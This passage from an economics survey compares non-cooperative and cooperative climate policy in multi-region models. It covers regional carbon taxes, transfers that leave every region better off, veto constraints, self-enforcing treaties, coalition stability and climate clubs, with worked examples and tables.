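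Chen and Shi also modeled governments that look ahead only 25, 50 or 100 years and assume that everyone else will keep doing what they do now. Warming is slightly higher than in the open-loop equilibrium, and highest with the shortest horizon. Short-sightedness therefore adds to the damage, but most of the damage results from governments ignoring people in other countries.

Chen and Shi also varied the planner's weights, dividing the regions into developed and developing ones and moving almost all the weight from one group to the other. Final warming stayed between 2.8 and 3.3°C, which suggests that the weights matter much less than cooperation does. Neither group's total welfare changed by more than 0.6 per cent, but this figure is not very informative because it is a percentage of a sum of utilities, whose zero point is arbitrary.

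Unlike the 1996 model, this one treats Africa and Latin America each as a single government, which overstates how much they abate alone.

### A carbon tax for each of ten regions

In RICE, each region's policy has to be computed numerically. Hillebrand and Hillebrand (2023), in *Win as a Team or Fail as Individuals*, derived a formula for each region's policy in their model, and Hillebrand (2025), in a revision under the same title, updated the model with a new description of the climate and new data. Regions in the model produce with capital and fossil fuel, trade both on world markets, and take world prices and other regions' emissions as given.

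A carbon stock $S$ destroys the share $1-e^{-\gamma_i S}$ of region $i$'s output. One more unit of carbon in the air therefore costs the region $\gamma_i Y_i$ in output. If utility is logarithmic and output and consumption grow at the same rate, the region's best carbon tax is

$$\tau_i = \gamma_i Y_i \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\beta^n\delta_n$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor for a period of ten years and $\delta_n$ is the share of a tonne still in the air after $n$ periods. Growth does not appear in the sum. Richer people in the future lose more output to each tonne, but each dollar they lose matters proportionally less to them.

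The tax is the region's domestic carbon cost, meaning the damage that one tonne does inside the region. A planner for the whole world sets the global carbon cost, which is the sum of the domestic ones:

$$\tau = \sum_i \tau_i$$

The United States produced output worth 189.5 trillion dollars in 2011–2020. A billion tonnes of carbon destroys 0.00412 per cent of that output, so one tonne costs the country 7.81 dollars per decade. In the 2025 version, carbon never leaves the air, and at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year the discount factors for the current and all later decades sum to 7.13. Multiplying the two gives a tax of 55.70 dollars per tonne of carbon, or 15.20 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Economic growth raises the tax to 18.10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide by the next decade.

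The table shows the simulated results for 2021–2030. Taxes are in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon over the decade.

| | Tax, acting alone | Emissions, acting alone | Emissions, full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.1 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| OECD Europe | 10.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Other high-income | 6.3 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
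| China | 16.9 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| India | 11.0 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Russia | 5.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Other upper-middle-income | 18.6 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Other lower-income | 26.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| World | | 74.7 | 26.6 |

With full cooperation, every region charges 117.10 dollars, almost exactly the sum of the ten separate taxes. World emissions are 64 per cent lower than in the equilibrium. Hillebrand assumes that each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the world by 2°C, so the difference of 48 billion tonnes in one decade changes warming by about 0.1°C. Warming passes 2°C before 2080 if the regions act alone, but stays below that level until 2250 if they cooperate fully.

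The model's demand for fuel gives a rough estimate of the welfare gap, which Hillebrand does not report. Each tonne avoided saves the world 117.10 dollars in damage plus the cost of extracting the fuel, but loses the output the fuel would have added. Over the decade, the net gain from cooperation is about 12 trillion dollars, or 0.9 per cent of world output, excluding any effect on investment. The loss from non-cooperation is far larger than in the 1996 model but far smaller than in the North–South calibration, where it was 470 per cent in equivalent consumption.

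The planner here has a single world budget, like the global planner. It maximises the utility that one imaginary consumer would get from the whole world's consumption, without determining who consumes what. It can ignore distribution because everybody has the same kind of utility function, capital moves freely and carbon harms only production. Under these conditions, redistribution doesn't change anyone's best level of emissions, and there is no loss from missing transfers.

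Hillebrand calls the equilibrium subgame perfect, but the proof shows only that no region would want to change course later if all regions have kept to their plans so far. This is weaker than Markov perfection, though the difference is probably small here because a tonne of emissions does nearly the same proportional damage whatever the size of the stock.

Other models do let regions respond to the state of the climate. *Climate Policy under Cooperation and Competition between Regions with Spatial Heat Transport* (Cai, Brock and colleagues) divides the world into a North and a Tropic-South, and includes poleward heat transport, permafrost thaw and tipping points. In both regions, the carbon tax is much lower in the equilibrium than under the planner. *The Carbon Abatement Game* (Hambel, Kraft and Schwartz, 2018) derives formulas for domestic and global carbon costs when future output and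 emissions are uncertain.

### Cooperation without the United States or China

In two further simulations by Hillebrand, nine regions cooperate and one stays out. The members count only their own domestic carbon costs, so their tax falls by roughly the absent region's share of the total.

| | Members' tax | Outsider's tax | World emissions | Cut relative to the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
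| Everyone cooperates | 117.1 | | 26.6 | 64% |
| United States stays out | 99.2 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 52% |
| China stays out | 100.5 | 16.9 | 41.3 | 45% |

A coalition without the United States achieves about 81 per cent of the cut that full cooperation would bring, and one without China 69 per cent. China's absence matters more because China burns nearly twice as much carbon as the United States, even though the two countries' taxes are similar. The outsider's share of world emissions grows over time. Either coalition can keep warming below 2°C until about 2150, while full cooperation can do so for a century longer.

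These figures overstate what the coalitions would achieve. The simulations assume that fossil fuel is unlimited and always sells at its extraction cost, so the outsider's emissions are the same whether or not the other nine cooperate. In reality, a coalition that burned less would lower the world price of fuel, and outsiders would burn more. The general theory allows for scarce fuel but still assumes that no region tries to influence world prices. A large importer might want a higher carbon tax to make its imports cheaper, and a large exporter might want a lower one.

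Technology improves by itself in these simulations, at about 1 per cent a year. If countries instead have to pay for research, they can free-ride on that as well. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg (2019), in *Non-cooperative and cooperative climate policies with anticipated breakthrough technology*, call this double free-riding, in which countries pollute too much and invest too little in the clean technology that would make abatement cheap. Comparing carbon taxes does not measure this underinvestment. If one country's research lowers costs everywhere, underinvestment also makes each later emissions cut more expensive, for the planner as well as for countries acting alone.

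### Transfers that leave every region better off

Cooperation raises world consumption, but the common tax could leave some regions worse off than in the equilibrium. Hillebrand therefore works out how the regions could share the carbon revenue so that each gains.

Let $\lambda$ be the gain from cooperation in equivalent consumption, and let $\mu_i^N$ be region $i$'s share of world consumption in the equilibrium. With free capital markets and identical tastes, this share stays constant over time. Under cooperation there is more to share, so the region does at least as well as before if its new share satisfies

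$$\mu_i \ge \frac{\mu_i^N}{1+\lambda}$$

The minimum shares add up to $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is less than one, so some division always benefits everyone. The regions can bargain over the remaining $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of world consumption.

The formula for the transfers turns these shares into money. Let $M$ be the world's lifetime income including carbon revenue $T$, and let $M_i$ be what region $i$ earns under the common tax before it receives any of the revenue. Its share $\theta_i$ of the revenue must then be at least

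$$\theta_i \ge \frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{\mu_i^N}{1+\lambda}\,M - M_i\right]$$

Suppose $M$ is 1,000, carbon revenue is 8 and cooperation is worth 0.9 per cent. Region A had 40 per cent of world consumption and now earns 395 before transfers. It needs 396.4 to be as well off as before, so it must receive at least 1.4 of the 8 units, or 18 per cent. Region B had 60 per cent and now earns 597, but needs only 594.7. It could give up all the carbon revenue, pay another 2.3 and be no worse off than before. The two regions have 8.9 units to bargain over.

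Because the formula depends only on lifetime totals, a region could receive all its money early, which would help with the timing problem that Nordhaus and Yang found. This requires free borrowing between regions. A poor government that cannot borrow against future payments would care a great deal about when they arrive.

The simulated tax and emissions imply carbon revenue of about 11 trillion dollars in 2021–2030 under full cooperation. Hillebrand does not simulate the transfers, so it is unclear which of the ten regions would pay and how much. The guarantee is only that each region does better than if nobody cooperated. A region might do better still by staying out while the others cooperate. For example, the United States could keep its tax at about 18 dollars and still get most of the benefit of the other regions' tax of 99 dollars.

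### What makes the gap large or small?

**The size of the players.** Suppose country $i$ suffers the share $s_i$ of the world's damage and produces the share $e_i$ of its emissions. Acting alone, it charges the fraction $s_i$ of the planner's tax, so the average tax, weighted by emissions, is the fraction

$$\sum_i e_i s_i$$

of the planner's. With $n$ identical countries this is $1/n$. The figures in Hillebrand give about 12 per cent, as in a world of eight equal countries. The 4 per cent in Nordhaus and Yang corresponds to about 26.

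Most of this difference probably comes from how the models treat groups of countries. Hillebrand's highest non-cooperative tax, 26.20 dollars, is for the lower-income group, which includes dozens of governments. If that group were split into fifty equal countries acting separately, each would charge about 52 cents. If the upper-middle-income group were also split this way, the world average would fall from about 14 to 10.50 dollars. In the 1996 model, where small countries do act separately, the European Union and the United States charge the most.

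The gap also depends on how output is measured. Hillebrand adjusts for the lower prices in poor countries, which makes their economies, and so their domestic damage, look larger than they do at the market exchange rates that the 1996 study uses.

Assuming that carbon stays in the air longer raises the cooperative tax but leaves each region's own tax at roughly the same share of it. In Hillebrand and Hillebrand, the cooperative tax for 2020 was 43.11 dollars when about half of each tonne left the air almost at once and part of the rest decayed slowly. Dropping all decay multiplies the sum in the tax formula by 2.1, and higher output accounts for the rest of the increase to 117.10 dollars. Because this factor of 2.1 also applies to every region's own tax, the United States acting alone charges about 16 per cent of the cooperative tax in both versions, and the emissions-weighted average across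 regions stays at about 12 per cent.

The discount rate too changes all the taxes in the same proportion. Raising it from 1.5 to 3 per cent would lower every tax in the 2025 version by about 47 per cent.

**How easily the economy can do without fossil fuel.** The tax formula doesn't contain this, but the emissions gap depends on it almost entirely. In the 2025 calibration, fuel costs 21.50 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide before tax. Moving from acting alone to cooperation raises what an American firm pays from 39.60 to 138.60 dollars, a factor of 3.5. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.75, fuel use falls to

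$$3.5^{-0.75} = 0.39$$

of its former level, which matches the simulated fall from 10.7 to 4.1 billion tonnes.

Hillebrand chose 0.75 as a value between two published estimates, 0.02 and 2. With 0.02, the same rise in price would cut American emissions by less than 3 per cent, and with 2 it would cut them by 92 per cent. The 64 per cent gap in world emissions is therefore much less certain than the gap in taxes. Another problem is that the fuel price comes from the cost of mining coal. Oil costs far more per tonne of carbon, so a tax raises the price of oil by a smaller proportion.

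The model's starting point is also doubtful, because the calibration treats observed emissions in 2011–2020 as an equilibrium in which each region already charged its domestic carbon cost. That cost was about 15 dollars in the United States, which had no national carbon tax in those years. The simulated world then emits a fifth less in the next decade even without cooperation, 74.7 billion tonnes compared with 93.9 billion.

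### If the damage at home is much larger

The calibrations above assume fairly mild damage. In Hillebrand's, one degree of warming lowers output by about 1 per cent in Europe, 2 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in the lower-income countries. The world average is about 2.2 per cent.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated a loss of 12 per cent of world output per degree of warming. Most earlier studies compared countries that had unusually warm years with countries that did not, which leaves out any effect a warm year has on all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead used changes in global temperature, which are more closely linked to extreme weather. In the first version of the paper, they estimated the global carbon cost at 1,056 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. A country with a fifth of that damage would have a domestic cost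 of about 211 dollars per tonne. They concluded that large economies such as the United States would benefit from decarbonising even if no other country did.

In Hillebrand's formula, a loss of 12 per cent per degree would multiply the taxes by almost six. The table shows the effect on the United States in 2021–2030 if the rest of the calibration stayed the same.

| | Original damage | 12% of output per degree |
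|---|---|---|
| Tax, acting alone | $18 | about $105 |
| Tax, full cooperation | $117 | about $680 |
| Emissions, acting alone | 10.7 | about 4.5 |
| Emissions, full cooperation | 4.1 | about 1.2 |

Higher damage estimates strengthen the case for acting alone without weakening the case for cooperation. Under the higher estimate, the United States acting alone would cut its emissions almost as far as full cooperation required under the original estimate. The gap between acting alone and cooperating would halve, from 6.6 billion tonnes to 3.3 billion. But the United States would still ignore about 85 per cent of the harm it does, and each remaining tonne would do six times as much harm as under the original estimate.

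The estimate is open to serious objections. There is only one world temperature, so about sixty years of data contain few independent observations. A few warm years that coincided with worldwide recessions or oil shocks could distort the result, even with controls for such events. The temporary warming of an El Niño year may also be a poor guide to the effects of permanent warming. People can adapt to a lasting change, but it can also do damage that one hot year does not.

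The estimate also fits government behaviour badly. With damage this large, the formula gives the United States a selfish carbon tax of almost 90 dollars in 2011–2020. Either its government did not believe the damage was this large, or it did not maximise national welfare in the way the equilibrium assumes.

Domestic costs can also be high if warming slows economic growth. Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas (2023), in *Climate Change Impact on Economic Growth*, find that regional carbon costs are then high whether or not regions cooperate, so strict policy is in each region's own interest. Costs are high because the losses accumulate. If warming lowers output by 1 per cent in every year, the discounted loss under logarithmic utility is $1/\rho$ per cent of a year's output. If it lowers growth by 1 percentage point in every year, the loss is roughly $1/\rho^2$ per cent, which is 67 times as much at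 a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether warming slows growth permanently, and a few decades of data can hardly settle that.

### Which figures can be compared?

The table compares the main results. Carbon prices are in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. For the two later models, the prices when regions act alone are emissions-weighted averages of the regional taxes.

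| | Nordhaus and Yang | Hillebrand and Hillebrand | Hillebrand | Chen and Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | about 190 countries in 10 regions | 10 regions | 10 regions | 12 regions |
| Planner | Negishi weights, no transfers | World consumption, transfers possible | World consumption, transfers possible | Negishi weights, no transfers |
| Discount rate | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | Not stated |
| Average price, acting alone | 0.07 (in 2000) | 5 (in 2020) | 14 (2021–2030) | Not stated |
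| Price, cooperation | 1.69 | 43 | 117 | Differs by region |
| Price alone as share of cooperative price | 4% | 12% | 12% | Not stated |
| Emissions cut from cooperating | 8% | 49% | 64% | Shown only in graphs |
| Warming, acting alone | 2.97°C in 2100 | Passes 2°C around 2070 | Passes 2°C before 2080 | About 6°C in 2620 |
| Warming, cooperation | 2.84°C in 2100 | 1.9°C in 2100 | Below 2°C until 2250 | About 3°C in 2620 |
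| Welfare gap | $301 billion, at most 0.05% of consumption | Not stated | Roughly 0.9% of output in 2021–2030 | Not stated |

The price shares are the most comparable row, because discounting, inflation and the carbon cycle largely cancel out of them. The shares still differ, at 4 and 12 per cent, mainly because the models divide the world differently. The price levels are not comparable, because they refer to different decades and use different discount rates, and the 1996 prices are in 1990 dollars. The warming figures are also for different dates. The two welfare figures indicate only orders of magnitude, because one covers all future years and the other a single decade.

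In *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon*, Cai, Malik and Shin (2023, revised January 2026) calculate a Nash equilibrium in which warming reaches only 1.7°C by 2100. This result does not belong in the table because the regions have already accepted emission caps based on the Paris Agreement, and agreeing on caps and keeping to them is a large part of cooperation. Within the caps, the regions act selfishly and trade permits, at a price of 923 dollars per tonne of carbon in 2050, or about 252 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Each region's marginal abatement cost exceeds the permit price by its domestic carbon cost.

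A model would need both a global and a restricted planner, and weights that favor redistribution, to measure the loss from missing transfers in the world economy. Regional carbon prices vary widely under Lang's utilitarian planner, which suggests that the loss could be large.

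## What can be achieved if any country may refuse to take part?

The restricted planner respects national sovereignty in the sense that each country has its own budget. But it ignores another aspect of sovereignty, the right to refuse an agreement, because it can make a country spend more on the public good than its government would agree to. Economists model this right as a participation constraint, which requires that no country be worse off in an agreement than it would be by refusing.

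### Giving each country a veto

The two countries in the earlier example have 170 and 30 units of resources. We assume that both return to the equilibrium if either refuses to take part. The table shows each country's welfare, $\ln C_i + \ln B$.

| | Equilibrium | Restricted planner | Global planner | Best plan with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 8.885 | 8.768 | 8.517 | 8.885 |
| Poor country | 7.844 | 8.132 | 8.517 | 7.928 |
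| Sum | 16.729 | 16.899 | 17.034 | 16.814 |

The rich country would reject both planners' plans. The last column maximises summed welfare subject to neither country losing. To find it, note that the rich country's welfare is $\ln(C_R B)$, so it accepts a plan if

$$C_R B \ge 85 \times 85 = 7225$$

and the poor country accepts if $C_P B \ge 30 \times 85 = 2550$. Both planners' plans violate the rich country's condition, so the best acceptable plan only just meets it, with $C_R = 7225/B$. The world budget then leaves the poor country with $C_P = 200 - B - 7225/B$. Since the rich country's welfare is now fixed, all that remains is to make the poor country's as high as possible, which means maximising

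$$C_P B = 200B - B^2 - 7225$$

The maximum is at $B = 100$. The rich country consumes 72.25 units and gives 97.75, while the poor country consumes 27.75 and gives 2.25.

This plan achieves half of the restricted planner's gain over the equilibrium and 28 per cent of the global planner's. All of the gain goes to the poor country and is worth 8.8 per cent of its consumption. The agreement nevertheless depends on the poor country contributing something. If it contributed nothing, the rich country's best choice for itself would be to give 85 units, and it would lose by giving more. If the poor country contributes 2.25 units, the rich country can give another 12.75 without being worse off.

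The derivation uses only the world budget, so a planner who could move resources between the countries would choose the same plan. In this example, the lack of transfers therefore causes no loss once the rich country has a veto. The plan satisfies Samuelson's rule because the marginal benefits, 0.7225 and 0.2775, sum to 1. Payments between countries can still matter when abatement costs differ.

The countries could also share the gain differently. With the public good at 100 units, the poor country would accept any contribution up to 4.5, at which point the rich country would get the whole gain.

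### Keeping a promise

A country that accepts a plan may still gain by not carrying it out. If the rich country gives its 97.75 units, the poor one does best by giving nothing, a gain worth 5.7 per cent of its consumption. The rich country could gain 2.7 per cent by breaking its own promise. Radner and Dutta, in *Self-Enforcing Climate-Change Treaties*, call a treaty self-enforcing if complying is in each country's interest when it expects the others to comply.

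Repetition can make a treaty self-enforcing. Suppose the countries play the game in every period and return to the equilibrium for ever once either of them cheats. With a discount factor of $\beta$, a country complies if

$$\text{gain from cheating once} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \times \text{loss in each later period}$$

The best plan with vetoes fails this test however patient the countries are. The rich country is as well off in the agreement as in the equilibrium, so the punishment would not make it worse off, and even a small gain from cheating is worth taking. It will comply only if it gets some of the benefit from the agreement. If the poor country gives 3 units instead of 2.25, both countries comply as long as $\beta$ is above about 0.71. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, the threat of punishment would work even if cheating went unpunished for 23 years. The extra 0.75 units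 lower the total gain from 50 to about 40 per cent of the restricted planner's.

*A strategic analysis of global warming* (Dutta and Radner, 2009) studies such threats in a model where damage is proportional to the carbon stock. For any positive discount factor, the threat of returning to the equilibrium supports some improvement for every country. A country acting alone already emits the amount that is best for itself, so a small cut barely lowers its payoff. It therefore gains little by cheating on an agreement to make small cuts, while it benefits from even the first tonne that other countries cut. If countries are patient enough, the threat supports the full optimum.

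In Dutta and Radner's calibration, the optimum requires emissions cuts of 8 to 10 per cent in developed economies and 28 to 34 per cent in China and other developing economies. The threat is strong enough to support the optimal cuts in every region except Eastern Europe. Russia would have to cut by 39 per cent, but the threat supports only 20 per cent. For Ukraine the figures are 40 and 19 per cent. The threat is weaker against a country that gains little from lower emissions abroad, because that country would lose little if the treaty collapsed.

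A harsher punishment can support deeper cuts. Dutta and Radner show that the worst equilibrium for a country that cheats has two stages. For one period, the other countries emit even more than they would without a treaty, which hurts everybody. They then switch to the equilibrium that is best for them, in which the offender typically has to keep its emissions very low permanently. The other countries are willing to carry out the first stage because they benefit from the second.

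Threats of this kind are credible only if governments will not reconsider, and after one country has cheated, all of them may prefer to forgive it and carry on. *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) proposes a milder penalty, in which a country that falls short must abate more in the next period and the others correspondingly less. Total abatement returns to the target, so the countries that complied benefit from enforcing the penalty and have no reason to waive it. The penalty still depends on the offender accepting a larger obligation when it could leave the treaty altogether.

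### If the others carry on without the refuser

The size of a voluntary agreement depends heavily on what the other countries do when one refuses. In an example with ten identical countries, abating $q$ units costs a country $q^2/2$, and each unit of total abatement is worth 1 to every country. In the Nash equilibrium, each country acts alone, abates 1 unit and has a payoff of 9.5. If they all cooperate, each abates 10 units and has a payoff of 50. When the game is repeated, the threat of returning to the Nash equilibrium supports full cooperation if the discount factor is at least one half.

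Now suppose that when a country leaves, the remaining members stay together and choose what is best for them. In a coalition of $s$ countries, each member counts the benefit to all $s$ and abates $s$ units, while each outsider abates 1. The payoffs are

$$\text{member: } 10 - s + \frac{s^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{outsider: } 10 - s + s^2 - \frac{1}{2}$$

| Members | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
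|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | |

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A country that leaves the coalition of ten gets 81.5 instead of 50. A member of a coalition of four gets 14, but would get 15.5 if it left. The incentive to leave disappears only when the coalition is down to three members, because a member then gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves.

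A country that leaves a coalition of four saves 7.5 in abatement costs. The three remaining members also abate less, because they no longer take the departing country's benefit into account. Total abatement falls by 6 units, which reduces that country's benefit by 6, so leaving makes it 1.5 better off. As coalitions grow, the saving from leaving rises faster than the lost benefit.

The limit of three doesn't depend on the number of countries. A coalition of three achieves 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation when there are ten countries, and about 0.1 per cent when there are a hundred. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similarly bleak conclusion with two models, one of stable coalitions and one of a repeated game in which countries may renegotiate punishments. Barrett found that an agreement could attract many members only when the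 gain from full cooperation was small. Members then do little more than they would have anyway, so they have little reason to leave.

### Farsighted countries, payments and exit costs

A government might expect its departure to lead others to leave. In the ten-country example, suppose a member leaves a coalition of eight. More countries would then leave until five remained, because each does better outside a coalition of five than inside one of seven. The first country to leave would get 29.5, compared with 34 if it had stayed. A coalition of eight is therefore stable if countries are farsighted, and it achieves 76 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. A coalition of ten is unstable because the first two countries to leave can count on the other eight staying.

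*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* credits Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) with introducing this kind of foresight. It falls between assuming that the remaining members always stay together when a country leaves and assuming, as Chander and Tulkens did in the 1990s, that the whole coalition breaks up. Under their assumption, all ten countries cooperate, because a country that leaves ends up with 9.5. But the other nine could still get 41.5 each by staying together, so it is hard to see why they would disband.

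In the paper's example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. Without payments or a cost of leaving, the only stable coalitions are pairs of vulnerable countries. Total emissions are 15.7 units when all four countries act alone, 14.4 when one such pair cooperates and 11.3 when all four cooperate.

The paper's payoffs also imply that payments between countries could bring country 4 into a coalition with countries 1 and 2. Country 4 loses 0.889 by joining rather than staying out, but countries 1 and 2 each gain 0.573 compared with leaving the group of three. Together they can compensate country 4 and still be better off, and emissions fall to 13.3. Payments cannot hold all four countries together, however, because the full coalition produces a total payoff of only 27.8, while the payoffs each country could get by leaving on its own add up to 29.0.

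A penalty for leaving, such as a fine or a loss of reputation, can close that gap. In this example, full cooperation becomes stable once the penalty reaches 1.424, nearly a third of what country 4 gets when it acts alone. But the penalty gives outsiders no reason to join. In the paper's model of how coalitions form, countries join or leave one at a time, and the process still ends with a coalition of two 81 per cent of the time. It reaches full cooperation only if country 4 happens to enter first. Country 4 can do so because the model counts a single country as a coalition, although a coalition of one changes nobody's emissions.

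### Investment before the next negotiation

Agreements usually expire, and the prospect of a new negotiation can discourage investment in clean technology. Suppose a country could spend 10 on technology that would save it 16 in future abatement costs. If other countries respond to its lower costs by demanding deeper cuts, and half of the saving goes to them, the country keeps only 8 and does not invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem. In a 2012 model, Bård Harstad showed that countries invest too little when a climate agreement is short or close to its end.

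This is a practical concern because the Kyoto and Paris agreements both use five-year commitment periods (Harstad, 2020, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*), while a power station lasts for decades. One remedy is a longer agreement, so that the country keeps its saving for longer. Another is tighter emission caps. Harstad (2025) argues for caps tighter than would be best for emissions alone, because scarcer permits encourage investment and other countries benefit from the resulting technology.

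Hold-up can also make large coalitions easier to sustain. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Marco Battaglini and Harstad let countries choose how long their agreement lasts. A large coalition signs a long agreement, which avoids the hold-up problem. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to join, and they then invest less. Free-riding is then less attractive, because the outsider benefits only from a much weaker agreement. If the treaty could also prescribe investment, there would be no hold-up problem, and this reason to join would disappear.

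### The largest cut that everyone would accept

In *Should We Stop the COPs?*, Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet (2026) estimate how far an agreement could cut emissions if every country had a veto. They study 69 countries that produce about 80 per cent of world emissions. Their planner minimises emissions instead of maximising welfare, and may use any transfers that leave each country at least as well off as it is now.

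Emissions fall until further cuts have used up the whole gain from cooperation, leaving every country exactly as well off as before. The result is a uniform carbon tax of 252 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and a 35 per cent cut in emissions. A planner who maximised the sum of the governments' objectives would choose a lower tax.

The agreement would require transfers of about 2.4 trillion dollars a year, or 3 per cent of world output. Production would move to countries that emit less per unit of output, so China and India would lose heavily without compensation. The United States would gain from the change in world prices and would have to pay 335 billion dollars, about five times its 2023 foreign aid budget. Italy and France would pay roughly 5 to 8 per cent of their output.

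The highest acceptable tax depends strongly on how much governments care about climate damage. Bourlès and colleagues infer this concern from the carbon prices each country actually charges, but cap it at the level justified by the estimated damage to that country. If the estimate covers only the next few years, the tax is 53 dollars and emissions fall by 7.5 per cent. With a long-run estimate, the tax is 563 dollars and emissions fall by 59 per cent.

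The model may overstate the cost of deep emissions cuts. Each country's emissions per unit of output are fixed, so a tax can reduce emissions only by reducing production or moving it elsewhere. World production falls by 20 per cent under the 252-dollar tax. When Bourlès and colleagues lower emissions per unit of output by 10 per cent in the dirtier countries, the acceptable tax rises to 324 dollars and the cut in emissions rises to about 45 per cent.

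Bourlès and colleagues call the agreement self-enforcing because countries would return to the status quo if anyone cheated. The agreement has the same weakness as the best plan with vetoes in the two-country example. Under it, every country is exactly as well off as in the status quo, so returning to the status quo is no punishment, and a country that gains anything before the others react will cheat. They acknowledge that a country may prefer to break the agreement while the others comply, and mention a solution in which each country pays a deposit in advance and gets money back as it reduces its emissions.

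### Different taxes instead of transfers

Much smaller payments may be enough if the aim is to maximise welfare and countries can charge different taxes. In *Carbon Taxes, Carbon Border Adjustments, and the World Trade Organization*, Ferguson, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2026) compare several agreements in a trade model with 19 regions. They choose welfare weights that give the planner no reason to redistribute at the start. The agreements in the last three rows of the table must leave every region at least as well off as it was without carbon taxes.

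| | Average tax per tonne | Cut in emissions | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions act alone | $3.97 | 9.6% | 1.45% |
| Planner's uniform tax, no vetoes | $51.25 | 49.8% | 5.15% |
| Uniform tax with transfers | $51.46 | 49.5% | 5.19% |
| Uniform tax without transfers | $29.67 | 38.0% | 4.71% |
| Different taxes in each region | $50.66 | 49.6% | 5.15% |

A uniform tax without transfers has to be low enough for the most reluctant region to accept. If taxes can differ between regions, ranging from 37 to 58 dollars, the regions achieve almost the same result as with transfers. (The slides' table labels this case as including transfers, but the text says the different taxes distribute the gains without any.) The uniform tax with transfers yields slightly higher welfare than the planner's tax, probably because the transfers themselves can raise the weighted sum once the tax has changed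 incomes.

These vetoes are fairly weak, because a region compares the agreement with a world that has no carbon taxes. But a region that refused might still benefit from everyone else's taxes, so Ferguson and colleagues also let one region threaten to stay out while the others continue. In that case, no uniform tax without transfers satisfies every region, but taxes that differ between regions still do.

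| Region that can threaten to stay out | Its own tax | Average tax in the other regions | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | $8.02 | $55.94 | 49.7% |
| China | $27.48 | $60.86 | 47.4% |
| United States | $49.67 | $50.51 | 49.6% |

The world loses little by accommodating one reluctant region, even China. But each row covers only a single threat. If all 19 regions could make the same threat at once, each would want a low tax for itself and high taxes for the rest, and there might be no set of taxes they would all accept.

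The two studies give different estimates of how much a tax reduces emissions. A tax of 51 dollars halves emissions in Ferguson and colleagues' trade model, while one of 252 dollars cuts them by only 35 per cent in Bourlès and colleagues' model. One likely reason is that buyers in the trade model can switch between 17 sectors as well as between countries, whereas the other model has only one polluting good.

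### Agreeing on total emissions

Humberto Llavador and John Roemer approach unanimity differently. They propose a single carbon price and a way of sharing the revenue that makes every country want the same total emissions. Let emitters everywhere pay a price $p$ per tonne, and let country $i$ receive a fixed share $a_i$ of the revenue. One more tonne brings the country $a_i p$ in revenue and causes it damage of $d_i$. Taking the price as given, it wants total emissions to rise if $a_i p$ is larger than $d_i$ and to fall if it is smaller. All countries therefore agree only if

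$$a_i p = d_i \quad \text{for every country } i$$

The shares add up to one, so adding these conditions together gives

$$p = \sum_i d_i \qquad\qquad a_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

The price of emitting a tonne equals the worldwide damage it does, and each country's share of the revenue equals its share of the damage. If a tonne does 20 dollars of damage in the North and 20 in the South, the price is 40 dollars and each gets half the revenue. If the North produces three quarters of emissions, it pays three quarters of the revenue and gets back half, so a quarter of the revenue moves from North to South.

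The mechanism secures agreement on total emissions but doesn't guarantee that every country wants to take part. A country that suffers no damage would pay for its emissions and receive nothing, so it would do better to refuse. The Lindahl equilibrium has the same problem.

### Making refusal expensive

Members of a climate club charge a common carbon tax and raise the cost of refusing to join by putting tariffs on imports from countries that stay out. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) looks for the tax, tariff and membership that maximise world welfare when countries may leave individually or in groups.

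The best club in Bourany's model has a carbon tax of 110 dollars a tonne and a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders. Russia and other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran stay out. If no country could refuse, the best tax would be 130 dollars. Lowering it to 110 brings in several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa that would reject the higher tax whatever the tariff. Including the fossil fuel producers as well would require a very low tax, and the loss from smaller emissions cuts everywhere else would exceed the gain from having those producers in the club.

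Higher tariffs cannot fully solve this problem because a country can lose at most its gains from trade, which are small for a relatively closed economy such as Russia's. Tariffs aimed at oil and gas exports work better because they reduce the producers' main source of income. With these tariffs, Bourany's club can include every country at the best tax.

Tariffs based only on the carbon in imported goods are much weaker. Production typically emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of goods, so a carbon price of 110 dollars a tonne adds only about 3 per cent to the cost of imports. Bourany calculates that the club would have to charge 1,250 dollars a tonne at the border to replace the 50 per cent tariff.

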